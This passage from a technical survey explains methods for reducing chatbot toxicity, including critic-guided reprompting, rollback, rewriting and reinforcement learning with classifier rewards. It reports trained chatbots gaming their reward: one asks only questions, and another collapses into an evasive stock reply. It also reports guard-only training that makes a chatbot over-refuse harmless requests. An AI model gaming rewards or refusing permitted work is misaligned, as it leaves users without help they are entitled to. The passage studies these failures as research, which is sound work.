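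The CRITIC experiments compared revising an answer with generating new ones only on factual questions, so they do not show that reprompting with a verdict works better than generating a new answer against toxicity. On the factual questions, revisions guided by criticism beat the best of several new answers by 3 to 5 percentage points on average with the OpenAI models. With three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, however, the best new answer did better in five of nine comparisons. Factual criticism also contains more information than a toxicity verdict, because it includes web search results.

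### More detailed verdicts

One percentage and one category do not identify the words the chatbot should change. *N-CRITICS* (Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) combined Perspective's verdict with those of several open chatbots, including the one that had written the draft, in one prompt. Like CRITIC, the system ran for up to four rounds and stopped once the toxicity score fell below 10%. On 1,700 non-toxic prompts, the average toxicity of the chatbot Wizard-13B fell from 0.213 to 0.068. Adding critics improved the results until there were about four, and each one added computation and delay.

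The N-Critics paper compares its toxicity score of 0.068 with CRITIC's 0.173 and concludes that its own method is better. However, 0.068 is an average over final outputs, while 0.173 is an expected maximum, which is bound to be higher.

*AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested more precise feedback. Its detector marks the harmful words in a text, rates each marked passage as mild or severe and names the group it targets. A small language model then rewrites the text with these notes in its prompt, reflects on its rewrite and revises it, for up to three rounds. The texts were social media posts in English, Chinese and Korean, not chatbot replies. Automatic toxicity scores averaged 0.84 for rewrites without notes, 0.35 with notes, and 0.25 with notes and reflection. The notes also helped preserve meaning, which a separate language model rated at 1.87 out of 5 without them and 3.00 with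 them.

However, the same judge rated the rewrites without notes slightly better at removing toxicity, at 4.37 compared with 4.00. The two measures conflict on the main effect, so the safer conclusion is that notes on individual words help the model keep the rest of the text. Park and colleagues say the benefit depends on the model and the language.

### Can newer models judge themselves?

CRITIC's finding about self-judgement dates from early 2023, and later results are more favourable. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave Zephyr-7B a general instruction to correct itself in each of ten rounds, with no outside verdict. Toxicity fell and then levelled off, on average within six rounds.

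The results likely differ in part because the two experiments gave the models different tasks. In CRITIC's version without Perspective, the model had to score its text before improving it, and a wrong score could end the loop early or direct the revision at the wrong fault. Zephyr was told to revise every reply, so it never had to decide whether anything was wrong. If this explanation is right, the models of 2023 were worse at detecting toxicity than at removing it. But revising every reply is wasteful when 98% of the drafts are already civil.

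Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, gave both jobs to the chatbot. Their framework, self-reflective detoxification, first has the model write freely in response to thousands of prompts from ToxiGen, a data set of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful. The model then picks out the toxic expressions in its own output, and the most frequent words become its signal list. The lists differ between models but typically include words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "hate".

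During generation, the system compares each new word with the list. If the word matches, the model gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the text so far is toxic. If the answer is yes, the model rewrites the text and continues from the new version. The list saves computation because the model does not have to check the text after every word. A list of 50 words gave the best balance between computation and effectiveness.

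The team tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama 3 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Without the framework, 34% to 40% of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts were toxic according to Perspective, compared with at most 0.02% of the rewritten texts. When the models instead used a simpler method, reasoning step by step about how to respond safely before replying, 0.07% to 1.25% of the results were toxic.

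These models can remove toxicity once they have detected it. The 0.02% covers only texts that the model itself flagged. Toxic sentences that contained no word from the list, or that the model classified as harmless, never reached the rewriting step. The framework was mainly meant to produce pairs of toxic and rewritten texts for further training, and the models trained on them still gave toxic continuations in 8% to 21.5% of cases.

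The quality of self-judgement varies enormously between models. Zhang, Jiang and Zou asked nine of them to label ToxiGen texts as toxic or harmless:

| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Toxic texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 53.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 46.4% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 19.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7% | 4.1% |
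| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 0% |

Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, explains the difference between the two versions of Llama 3.1. Llama 2 and Phi-3.5 also had this training, but they would still send a large share of harmless replies back for rewriting. The near-perfect result for Llama 3.1 may overstate its ability, because ToxiGen has been public since 2022 and the model may have seen some of it in training. For a model, judging text from another source is also not quite the same as judging its own draft partway through a conversation.

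A comparison with CMD, an earlier method that relies on Perspective, gives a little evidence on whether an outside judge would still have helped. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B on its own revisions and, separately, on CMD's. After training, 11.4% of the continuations were toxic with its own revisions and 14.4% with CMD's. CMD differs in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge, but it suggests that a recent model can do without Perspective when the toxicity is as blatant as in ToxiGen.

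Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for live replies in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*. They took the 1,000 prompts that had drawn the most toxic replies from Qwen-Turbo and had it revise its answers using feedback from either itself or Baidu's Ernie. They report that feedback from an external model reduced toxicity substantially. Some of that reduction would have occurred without feedback, because they chose the prompts for their extreme scores, and a second reply to such a prompt will usually score lower.

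A developer should therefore test how well the chatbot detects toxicity before relying on its verdicts. If it flags few harmless replies and misses few toxic ones on text like its own, it can replace the separate classifier in the reprompting loop. Otherwise, the separate classifier is still needed.

### Rolling back a few words

Reprompting with whole drafts prevents the chatbot from streaming its reply. *CARE* (Hu, Huang et al., 2025) applies the loop to short stretches instead. The system keeps the 40 newest tokens in a hidden buffer and shows the user everything before them. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model checks the whole reply so far. If it judges the text unsafe, the system deletes the buffer and returns the chatbot to its state 40 tokens earlier.

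The chatbot then receives the user's question, its rejected text and an instruction to criticise itself briefly, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the empty buffer, and the chatbot continues its reply from there. If the guard rejects the text again, the system repeats this up to five times. Because the criticism becomes part of the reply, the user sees the chatbot correct itself mid-answer. In the railway example, the traveller might read half a sentence about the booking and then an apology for the tone.

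The team tested CARE with the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B on BeaverTails, a set of questions meant to provoke many kinds of unsafe replies, not only toxic ones. A separate safety classifier counted 12.28% of the chatbot's replies as harmful when there was no intervention. In the table, quality is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the chatbot's reply to its own, and waiting is the average number of tokens for which the user saw no new text.

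| Method | Harmful replies | Quality | Waiting, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | – |
| Rollback, then a plain redraw | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Self-criticism removed nearly two-thirds of the harmful replies, while a plain redraw with the same guard, buffer and number of attempts removed less than a fifth. This is the most direct evidence that criticism helps. A redraw starts again from the same question and opening words, which had already led the chatbot towards a harmful answer.

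Each part of the instruction also works alone. Inserting only the opening apology left 6.09% of replies harmful, and asking for self-criticism without prescribing its first words left 5.79%. Replacing the apology with "...wait..." made almost no difference. A clear break with the text just written apparently matters more than a detailed diagnosis.

Contrastive decoding works on the token probabilities directly. At each step, the system also runs an "uncensored" version of the chatbot with instructions to behave badly, and subtracts that model's score for each possible next token from the chatbot's own:

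adjusted score = chatbot's score − α × uncensored model's score

With α = 1, this lowers the probability of any token that the uncensored model scores highly. That model also scores ordinary grammatical words highly, so subtracting its scores at every step ruined the text, including replies that had never been harmful. Quality fell to almost zero. When the system used the same technique only after the guard flagged a reply, quality recovered to 49.63 and fewer replies were harmful. The gain came from leaving harmless replies unchanged, which any loop with a reasonably accurate classifier can do.

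Every user waits 40 of the 57 tokens while the buffer first fills. The other 17 correspond to an average of 0.43 rollbacks per reply, since each rollback adds another 40 tokens. At 40 tokens a second, the total wait is about 1.4 seconds, not counting the time the guard needs. On ordinary traffic, with far fewer unsafe replies, it would be close to one second.

With a short buffer, more retries did not help beyond a certain point, and the share of harmful replies stayed near 4.5%. Lengthening the buffer while allowing only one retry lowered the share to about 1%, because the system could delete more of the text that led to the harmful output. However, the user then had to wait for about 120 tokens, or three seconds. A complete reply of 160 tokens takes four seconds, so streaming lost most of its advantage.

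CARE's instruction tells the chatbot that it was responding to a harmful request. This suits BeaverTails, but it would be wrong when a traveller asked a reasonable question and the chatbot replied with an insult. A developer who wanted to use CARE against toxicity would have to reword the instruction, and nobody knows whether the results would still hold.

### Rewriting compared with a canned reply

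A separate model can also do the rewriting. For *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) collected 160,000 Chinese dialogues from social media and had annotators mark unsafe replies, underline the words that made them unsafe and write safe alternatives. They then trained a checker to detect unsafe replies, a tagger to find the unsafe words and a small rewriter to produce a new reply from the user's message and the unsafe reply.

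The paper's opening example shows the advantage of rewriting a toxic reply over replacing it with a canned one. A user complains that Bill ate their donut and threatens to punch him. The chatbot calls the user a fool and says such a small matter is not worth a fight. A canned reply would change the subject to cats, while the rewriter keeps the advice and replaces the insult with a remark that the user is too impulsive. The paper offers this only as an illustration and does not measure how much better users find a rewritten reply.

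Indirect evidence suggests that most unsafe replies contain something worth keeping. When the team hid the words the tagger had marked, the checker accepted 86% of the replies it had previously rejected. The problem usually lay in a few words, and substituting a canned reply would have discarded the rest.

The team tested the rewriter on four Chinese chatbots with between 95 million and 970 million parameters, all tiny by current standards. Each chatbot gave between 440 and 503 unsafe replies to 14,632 prompts. A single rewrite reduced that number by 60% to 68%, according to the checker. Training the rewriter further, with the checker's score as the reward, increased the reduction to between 80% and 86%. When the rewriter couldn't see the user's message, 21% to 59% more unsafe replies remained, because some replies, such as agreeing with an insult, are unsafe only in context.

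Human raters compared 100 of the rewritten replies with the originals on a scale from 1 to 5. Fluency and coherence hardly changed, while informativeness fell from 2.85 to 2.75. The raters considered 36.5% of the rewritten replies unsafe, down from 92.6% of the originals. When it failed, the rewriter sometimes copied the unsafe reply unchanged and sometimes removed only part of the problem. For example, it deleted "stupid" from "He is such a stupid person", which leaves a sentence that is still irritating.

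### Delay, lost content and loops that never pass

Reprompting delays almost only the replies that fail the first check. Each further round requires a new draft and a new score, so the delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For a reply of 160 tokens at 40 tokens a second, three revisions increase the wait from 4 seconds to 16. If the classifier flags 2% of drafts and each of these needs two revisions, the average wait over all users rises by only 0.16 seconds. Users whose drafts are flagged wait much longer, including those whose harmless drafts the classifier flagged by mistake. Self-reflective detoxification is slower because the model can interrupt itself many times. With this method, models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took between 3 and 6.5 hours to process 3,000 prompts on a powerful graphics card, or roughly 4 to 8 seconds per prompt.

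Lost content is a more serious problem because it doesn't show up in a toxicity score. AEGIS changed a Chinese post claiming that disabled people are a burden to society into one saying that they are a part of society. The new sentence is harmless, but it states a different opinion. In self-reflective detoxification, the examples in the rewriting prompt encourage similar changes. One example changes "That idea is dumb and won't work" into a suggestion that the idea might need some refinement. A chatbot that learned from this example could tell someone that a dangerous plan needs refinement instead of saying that it will fail.

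Reprompting can change a text's meaning as well as lower its toxicity. Zhang, Jiang and Zou found that their framework's rewrites had a similarity of 0.79 to the original texts, where 1 means identical meaning. The figure was 0.93 for ParaDetox, a set of rewrites by crowdworkers who changed as little as possible. The framework's sentences were more fluent, at 0.99 compared with 0.77. Park and colleagues found that extra rounds can lower toxicity further but also move the meaning away from the original. A developer can limit this change in meaning by stopping at the first draft that passes and by checking each revision for similarity to the first draft as well as for toxicity.

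Reprompting, like repeated redrawing, can go on without ever producing an acceptable reply. Giving the chatbot the verdict makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, as the plateau in CARE's retries shows. The classifier can also make success impossible. If a user asks what a particular slur means and the classifier flags every text that contains the word, only revisions that don't answer the question will pass.

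## Reinforcement learning with the classifier as reward

Reinforcement learning uses the classifier's score during training to make the chatbot draft insults less often, whereas output filtering and reprompting deal with insults it has already drafted.

### The training objective

Most versions of the method try to maximise the same quantity, the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p₀)

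In this formula, p_θ is the chatbot in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and r(x, y) is the reward for reply y to message x. With a toxicity classifier, the simplest reward is 1 minus the toxicity score. E is the average over the training messages and the chatbot's current replies to them. The KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) term is the average of log[p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] over those same replies. It is zero when p_θ and p₀ are identical, and it grows as the chatbot shifts probability towards replies that were unlikely under p₀. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily that shift is penalised.

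Without the penalty, nothing in this objective would keep the replies useful. A toxicity classifier gives "Thank you for your message" an excellent score whatever the user wrote, so a chatbot that always gave this reply would earn nearly the maximum reward.

The best possible solution to the objective has a simple form:

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose civil replies have a reward of 1 and insults a reward of 0. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of an insult by exp(−1/β), so the rate of insults falls but never reaches zero. If 2% of the railway chatbot's replies were insulting at the start, β = 1 leaves 0.75%, and β = 0.2 leaves about 0.014%, or one reply in 7,300.

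Civil replies keep the same proportions relative to one another, so an ideally trained chatbot would be about as varied and fluent as before. As β approaches zero, it would write as if a perfect filter had replaced every insult with a newly sampled civil reply. Real training falls short of this, partly because classifiers also score some civil replies higher than others, and partly because the algorithm learns from only a sample of replies.

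### One training step

A single step for the traveller's message looks like this:

1. The chatbot writes a group of replies, for example eight.
2. The classifier scores each reply, and the system turns the scores into rewards.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each reply.
4. It raises the probability of the replies that did better than average and lowers the probability of the others, in proportion to the difference. The KL penalty pulls the chatbot back towards the original.

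GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models, scores each reply by how far its reward is from the group's average. If six civil replies earn 0.95 each and two insulting ones earn 0.15 each, the average is 0.75, so each civil reply counts as +0.20 and each insult as −0.60. GRPO also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here 0.35, to give +0.58 and −1.73.

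When all eight replies earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the chatbot learns nothing about toxicity from that step. If 2% of replies contain an insult, about 85% of groups of eight contain none. Training on ordinary messages would therefore waste most of the computation, so developers look for messages that provoke bad replies.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the older algorithm. It compares a reply's reward with the prediction of a second network, the value model, rather than with the rewards of other replies to the same prompt. The value model estimates how much reward the chatbot can expect from a given point in the text. PPO also limits each update. Once the probability of a token has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, moving it further in that step brings no benefit. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) criticizes such methods because they often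 double the number of parameters to train and need delicate tuning.

### Reward bands and ranked pairs

Quark, the algorithm that Lu and colleagues proposed instead, needs neither a value model nor a limit on updates. It repeats three operations:

1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts, Perspective scores them, and the system adds them to a growing pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into five bands of equal size. Each band has its own marker, a special token that goes in front of the prompt.
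3. The model practises predicting the texts in all five bands, each with its marker in place. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original.

In the next round, the model writes with the top band's marker in front of every prompt. The pool gradually fills with milder text, and the standard for the top band rises. The same marker is kept when people use the model after training. Quark uses only the ranking of the scores, so a score of 0.8 doesn't have to mean a probability of 80%. But the model also learns what bottom-band text is like, so it can still write toxic text if someone supplies the wrong marker.

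DPO (direct preference optimization) does without a numerical reward during training. Its data are pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected. A classifier can produce such pairs by ranking replies that the chatbot wrote beforehand. The training loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · [log(p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where y⁺ is the preferred reply, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula follows from the ideal solution above. Solving that equation for the reward gives r = β · log(p*/p₀) + β · log Z(x), and the awkward term Z(x) cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's. DPO can therefore pursue the same objective as PPO while training on a fixed file of examples. Many papers list it under reinforcement learning for that reason, although the chatbot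 never writes anything during training.

Ranked pairs of responses, though convenient, go out of date as the chatbot changes during training, because they show what it wrote at the start. Ranking also discards the size of the difference between scores. Unless the developer removes close calls, a pair with toxicity scores of 0.93 and 0.05 counts as much as one with scores of 0.06 and 0.05.

### Early experiments with dialogue

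Researchers used toxicity classifiers to train chatbots before the current generation of language models. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, report that Saleh and colleagues did so in 2019, with a classifier trained on a public competition's data set of toxic comments.

Jaques and colleagues computed the same toxicity score for their chatbots, as one of about 30 candidate rewards. They then checked which candidates were higher for replies that users had upvoted than for those they had downvoted, and trained on eight of them. Most of the eight measured positive qualities or similarity to the user's own words. Toxicity was not one of the eight, so the study has no results for toxicity as a reward.

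Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of about 45,000 exchanges with users. The KL penalty is meant to keep a chatbot from exploiting its reward. Without it, one chatbot that was rewarded for asking questions did nothing else, producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?". Raters chatted with each version and scored five qualities on seven-point scales. Two versions without the penalty totaled 8.7 and 9.4, and the best version with it totaled 12.2, but the chatbot with no reinforcement learning totaled 16.0. The researchers suspect that their small data set led the trained chatbots to repeat a few conversations that had once gone well.

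Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made toxicity the whole reward. Their chatbot was BlenderBot, a small model with 90 million parameters, and the reward was +1 for a harmless reply and −1 for a toxic one. Three detectors decided between them:

- Perspective looked for open abuse.
- ToxiGen HateBERT, a model from Microsoft, looked for hateful statements without any abusive words.
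- ToxDialogDefender, which the team built, read the conversation as well and looked for replies that are toxic only in context, such as agreeing with a hateful remark.

A simple formula combined the first two scores, and the context detector checked whatever passed. Combining the scores was worthwhile because the classifiers had different strengths. On ToxiGen's statements about minority groups, Perspective had an F1 of only 0.58 and HateBERT 0.88, but on openly abusive comments Perspective had 0.92 and HateBERT 0.82. Training a chatbot on Perspective's score alone would have done little to discourage politely worded hatred.

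To find provocative messages, the team took 1.5 million comments from a political board on the forum 4chan and sent them to the chatbot. About 14% drew a toxic reply, which gave them some 210,000 messages to train on. They then ran PPO with a KL penalty in three versions:

| Version | Toxic replies | Coherence, 0 to 1 | Grammar and focus, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.9% | 0.988 | 0.816 |
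| Most probable reply, 80/20 mix of messages | 10.9% | 0.990 | 0.825 |
| Randomly drawn reply, 80/20 mix of messages | 4.9% | 0.991 | 0.839 |
| Most probable reply, 50/50 mix of messages | 5.9% | 0.991 | 0.847 |

With the same mix of toxic and non-toxic training messages, drawing replies at random during training halved the remaining toxicity. Training can only reinforce replies that the chatbot has produced, and a chatbot that always writes its most probable reply produces few alternatives.

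The figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the team names no separate judge of toxicity and appears to have measured it with the same detectors that supplied the reward. Results were best after 10 to 20 rounds of training. After that, the chatbot began to ignore the message and give a stock reply, "I'm not sure what you're talking about", followed by a request to explain. This reply is civil and grammatical, so toxicity and grammar scores cannot detect the problem. The KL penalty was applied throughout training but did not prevent it.

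### Toxicity, fluency and variety in GPT-2 Large

The most quoted figures for reinforcement learning against toxicity come from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on the non-toxic prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts*. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) collects them in one table. The probability of toxicity falls from 0.254 for the original model to 0.044 with PPO, 0.035 with Quark and 0.026 with DPO. Perplexity also falls, from 25.57 to 14.27, 12.47 and 21.59 respectively, which would mean that the trained models write more predictable text.

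Most of that comparison is invalid. The untrained model and DPO were run for the 2025 paper, but the PPO and Quark figures are copied from Lu and colleagues, whose own baseline was 0.520 and not 0.254. Sorting the results by the paper that first reported them gives a different picture:

| Model | Reported in | Probability of toxicity | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
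|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 2022 | 0.520 | 0.527 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| PPO | 2022 | 0.044 | 0.218 | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 2022 | 0.035 | 0.196 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 2025 | 0.254 | 0.385 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| DPO | 2025 | 0.026 | 0.180 | 21.59 | 0.76 |

PPO and Quark raised perplexity slightly compared with their proper baseline. The apparent fall comes from mixing results from two papers. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the error by reprinting the same rows under the same baseline.

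Jigsaw's updates to Perspective are the most likely reason one model's probability of toxicity halved between the two papers. The updates cannot explain the gap in perplexity, which does not depend on Perspective, so the teams must also have generated or measured the text differently.

Even the 2022 rows are flawed, because Lu and colleagues took the baseline of 0.520 from an earlier publication but scored their own outputs between January and May 2022. An update to Perspective could therefore account for part of the improvement, though hardly for most of it. Even if the true baseline had been as low as 0.254, PPO would still have cut the probability of toxicity by 83% and Quark by 86%.

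The cleanest single result is DPO's fall from 0.254 to 0.026, which would be a drop from about 1.2% to 0.1% per continuation if every prompt carried the same risk. Quark's narrow lead over PPO is also a fair comparison, since one team ran both, but human raters did not confirm it. They compared pairs of continuations of the benchmark's prompts and found Quark's less toxic in 12% of cases and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. Compared with the untrained model's continuations, they found Quark's less toxic in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. They also preferred Quark's fluency to the untrained model's, by 26% to 19%.

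The training also reduced toxicity on a different kind of prompt. Lu and colleagues tested the same models on openings for short stories, which were not used in training. The probability of toxicity was 0.610 for the untrained model, 0.048 for PPO and 0.018 for Quark.

All three algorithms made the text less varied. The last column of the table gives the number of different word pairs in the continuations, relative to their length. This number fell most with DPO. *TRACE Back from the Future* also measured entropy, which expresses how unpredictable a continuation is as a whole, and found that it fell from 52.1 to 39.5 with DPO. Entropy is logarithmic, so this drop means the model was choosing among thousands of times fewer likely continuations. The ideal solution to the objective would have removed only toxic continuations.

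It is less clear whether readers would mind. The paper interprets low perplexity combined with low variety as a sign of repetitive, unnatural text. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma-2B, a newer Google model, DPO lowered the probability of toxicity from 0.23 to 0.06 and again reduced the variety of word pairs, from 0.86 to 0.74. Yet GPT-4o mini, as judge, rated the fluency of DPO's continuations at 3.94 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for the model before DPO, and found almost no loss of variety. A narrower range of phrasing may not matter at all for a railway chatbot, but it would matter more for one that helps people write fiction.

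The paper proposes a rival method, TRACE, which may bias its assessment of DPO. TRACE does not change the language model. It uses a small statistical model to estimate, before each word, how likely the rest of the text is to stay non-toxic. On GPT-2 Large it matched DPO's 0.026 with no loss in distinct word pairs, and generation took about 10% longer.

### Guard-only and hybrid rewards

GPT-2 cannot refuse a request because it only continues text, but a modern chatbot can, and a refusal is nearly always safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much the ability to refuse matters. The Qwen team used the 4-billion-parameter version of its guard model to train Qwen3-4B, a chatbot that can answer at once or write out its reasoning first, and compared two rewards.

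The guard-only reward depends on nothing but the guard's labels for the reasoning t and the answer y:

r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard labels both t and y safe, otherwise 0

"Controversial" text counts as not safe. The hybrid reward adds a second model, WorldPM-Helpsteer2, which gives each answer a score h for helpfulness:

- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is h or −10, whichever is lower.
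- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is h or −5, whichever is lower.
- In all other cases the reward is h.

A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 4 thus receives a reward of 4. A refusal receives −5 regardless of its wording, and an unsafe answer receives −10 regardless of its helpfulness, so safe answers rank above refusals and refusals rank above unsafe answers.

The training messages came from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful requests, some direct and some disguised. The chatbot wrote eight replies to each message, and the team dropped messages whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, since such groups provide no training signal. That left 13,700 messages for the mode with written reasoning and 6,700 for the mode without. The training algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

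The team evaluated the chatbot with two other models, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B, so that the same model did not both reward and grade it. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns measure general quality. Arena-Hard is the share of comparisons that the chatbot won on difficult everyday requests, and GPQA is a test of scientific knowledge.

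| Mode and reward | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| No reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 40.8 |
| With reasoning, before training | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 55.9 |
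| With reasoning, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 53.1 |
| With reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 51.2 |

With the guard-only reward, the chatbot became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. The hybrid reward also made it much safer, and it refused less often than before training.

The refusal column is hard to interpret because most of the test requests deserved a refusal and the report does not specify which requests the column covers. If it covers all 2,210, a chatbot that refused every harmful request and no others would score 90.5%. The guard-only chatbot's 96.6% would then mean that it refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests, or 64%. If the column covers only harmful requests, it does not measure over-refusal. In either case, the fall on Arena-Hard is consistent with some damage to ordinary use.

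The hybrid chatbot's refusal rate was only 5.3%, so it must have answered the great majority of harmful requests with something other than a refusal. The judges still considered most of those answers safe. Someone who asks for a cruel message to a colleague might get a firm but polite complaint. Such answers are harder to judge than a flat refusal, so the two judges differ more. WildGuard considered 1.9% of the hybrid chatbot's replies unsafe, and Qwen3-235B considered 13.5% unsafe. The Qwen team's summary quotes WildGuard's more favourable result.

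The team also concludes that the chatbot kept its general ability, which is roughly true when it doesn't use written reasoning. When it does, the hybrid version lost 4.7 points on GPQA and 2.1 on a mathematics test, but gained nearly 3 on Arena-Hard. The helpfulness reward apparently improved the kind of quality that the helpfulness model measures, without protecting other abilities.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless messages

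The Qwen team trained only on harmful requests and built the defence against refusals into the reward. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, put it into the choice of training messages instead. Their recipe, TARS, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones and applies a different reward to each:

- For a harmful request, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer for harassment, hate, violence and other categories. If the highest score m is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 1 − m.
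- For a harmless request, a general preference model scores how well the answer completes the task, and the system converts that score to a number between 0 and 1.

In both cases the reward drops to zero if the model does not separate its reasoning from its answer in the required format. The cut-off at 0.1 leaves the model free to vary its wording, since an answer that scores 0.08 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.01.

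The team first trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate about 3,600 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on 2,000 messages, with eight replies per message and a very small KL coefficient of 0.001. This took 5 to 10 hours on four graphics cards. By varying the share of harmful requests from 10% to 90%, they produced a series of models ranging from the most compliant to the most cautious. They measured safety by how often attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers failed, and they measured compliance on harmless questions that look dangerous.

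Kim and colleagues used different methods to train models on the same messages. TARS gave the best combinations of safety and compliance, and reinforcement learning without written reasoning did better than imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. DPO, on pairs ranked with the same reward, did worse than TARS, and changing the share of harmful requests barely changed how the DPO model behaved. DPO had excellent results on GPT-2, though, probably because avoiding crude language takes less judgement than telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. A fixed set of pairs may be enough for the easier task.

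The team also removed parts of the recipe one at a time. When they trained only on harmful requests, with only the safety reward, the reward soon reached its maximum, the replies became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too. This matches the guard-only result even though the chatbot, classifier and algorithm were all different, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to Qwen3Guard.

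Splitting the reward in two mattered less. When the team had the preference model score answers to harmful requests as well, so that a single reward covered everything, the resulting models had nearly the same tradeoff between safety and compliance. The split reward did offer a wider range, so the developer could gain more safety by giving up more helpfulness. Adding harmless questions that sound dangerous was more clearly useful, because it reduced refusals with no loss of safety.

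A model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 more thoroughly before reinforcement learning ended up with a narrower and worse set of trade-offs because its eight replies to a message were too similar, leaving the algorithm little to choose between. BlenderBot had similarly learned less when it wrote only its most probable reply.

A developer who wants to prevent insults could not use TARS unchanged, because its safety reward applies only to harmful requests. The angry traveller's message is a rude but harmless request, so an insulting reply would lose reward only if the preference model scored it lower for its tone. A reply to any message can be toxic, so the toxicity score has to be part of the reward for every message, as the guard's verdict is in Qwen's hybrid formula.

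## Rewarding prosocial replies

A toxicity score estimates how likely people are to object to a reply. A reply can be inoffensive without being prosocial, which means encouraging considerate behaviour or constructive talk.

Suppose a traveller writes to the railway chatbot: "Late again. That's what you get for hiring foreigners who can't read a timetable." The table lists four possible replies. Their scores are invented but plausible for a classifier that, like Perspective, scores each reply without the message before it.

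| Reply | Toxicity score | Reward (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "Did you know you can now reserve a space for your bicycle?" | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| "You make a fair point, and many passengers agree with you." | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "A late train is infuriating, and I can start your refund now. But it's unfair to say foreigners can't read. A signal fault caused the delay." | 0.20 | 0.80 |

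The average reward is 0.94, so a training step on these four replies would lower the probability of the only one that deals with both the delay and the prejudice. A classifier given the whole conversation would probably penalise the third reply for agreeing, but not score the fourth higher than the first two. A helpfulness score, as in Qwen's hybrid reward, would reward the refund but not necessarily the defence of the staff.

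### ProsocialDialog and Prost

Older chatbots often condoned harmful conduct. GPT-3 and two other models did so when a user said "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", according to *PROSOCIALDIALOG* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers blamed training conversations in which people mostly agree with each other. To counter this, they produced 58,137 dialogues in which one speaker says something cruel, prejudiced or dangerous and the other responds constructively.

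GPT-3 drafted the offending speaker's lines so that no person had to write them. Crowdworkers then chose or wrote one or two rules of thumb for each situation, such as "You should look out for others", and wrote a reply that followed them. Their instructions, which drew on psychology, were to ask a question before criticising, show empathy, and suggest a better way to behave.

The team trained a chatbot called Prost on these dialogues, mixed with ordinary conversations to keep it from criticising everything. One version wrote a rule of thumb before each reply. On 400 test dialogues, human judges preferred this version overall to GPT-3 by 75% to 11%, and to Instruct GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, by 59% to 20%. Prost had the advantage of being trained on dialogues like those in the test. Compared with Instruct GPT-3, judges saw no difference in respectfulness in 69%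 of comparisons, but they preferred Prost on prosociality by 52% to 12%.

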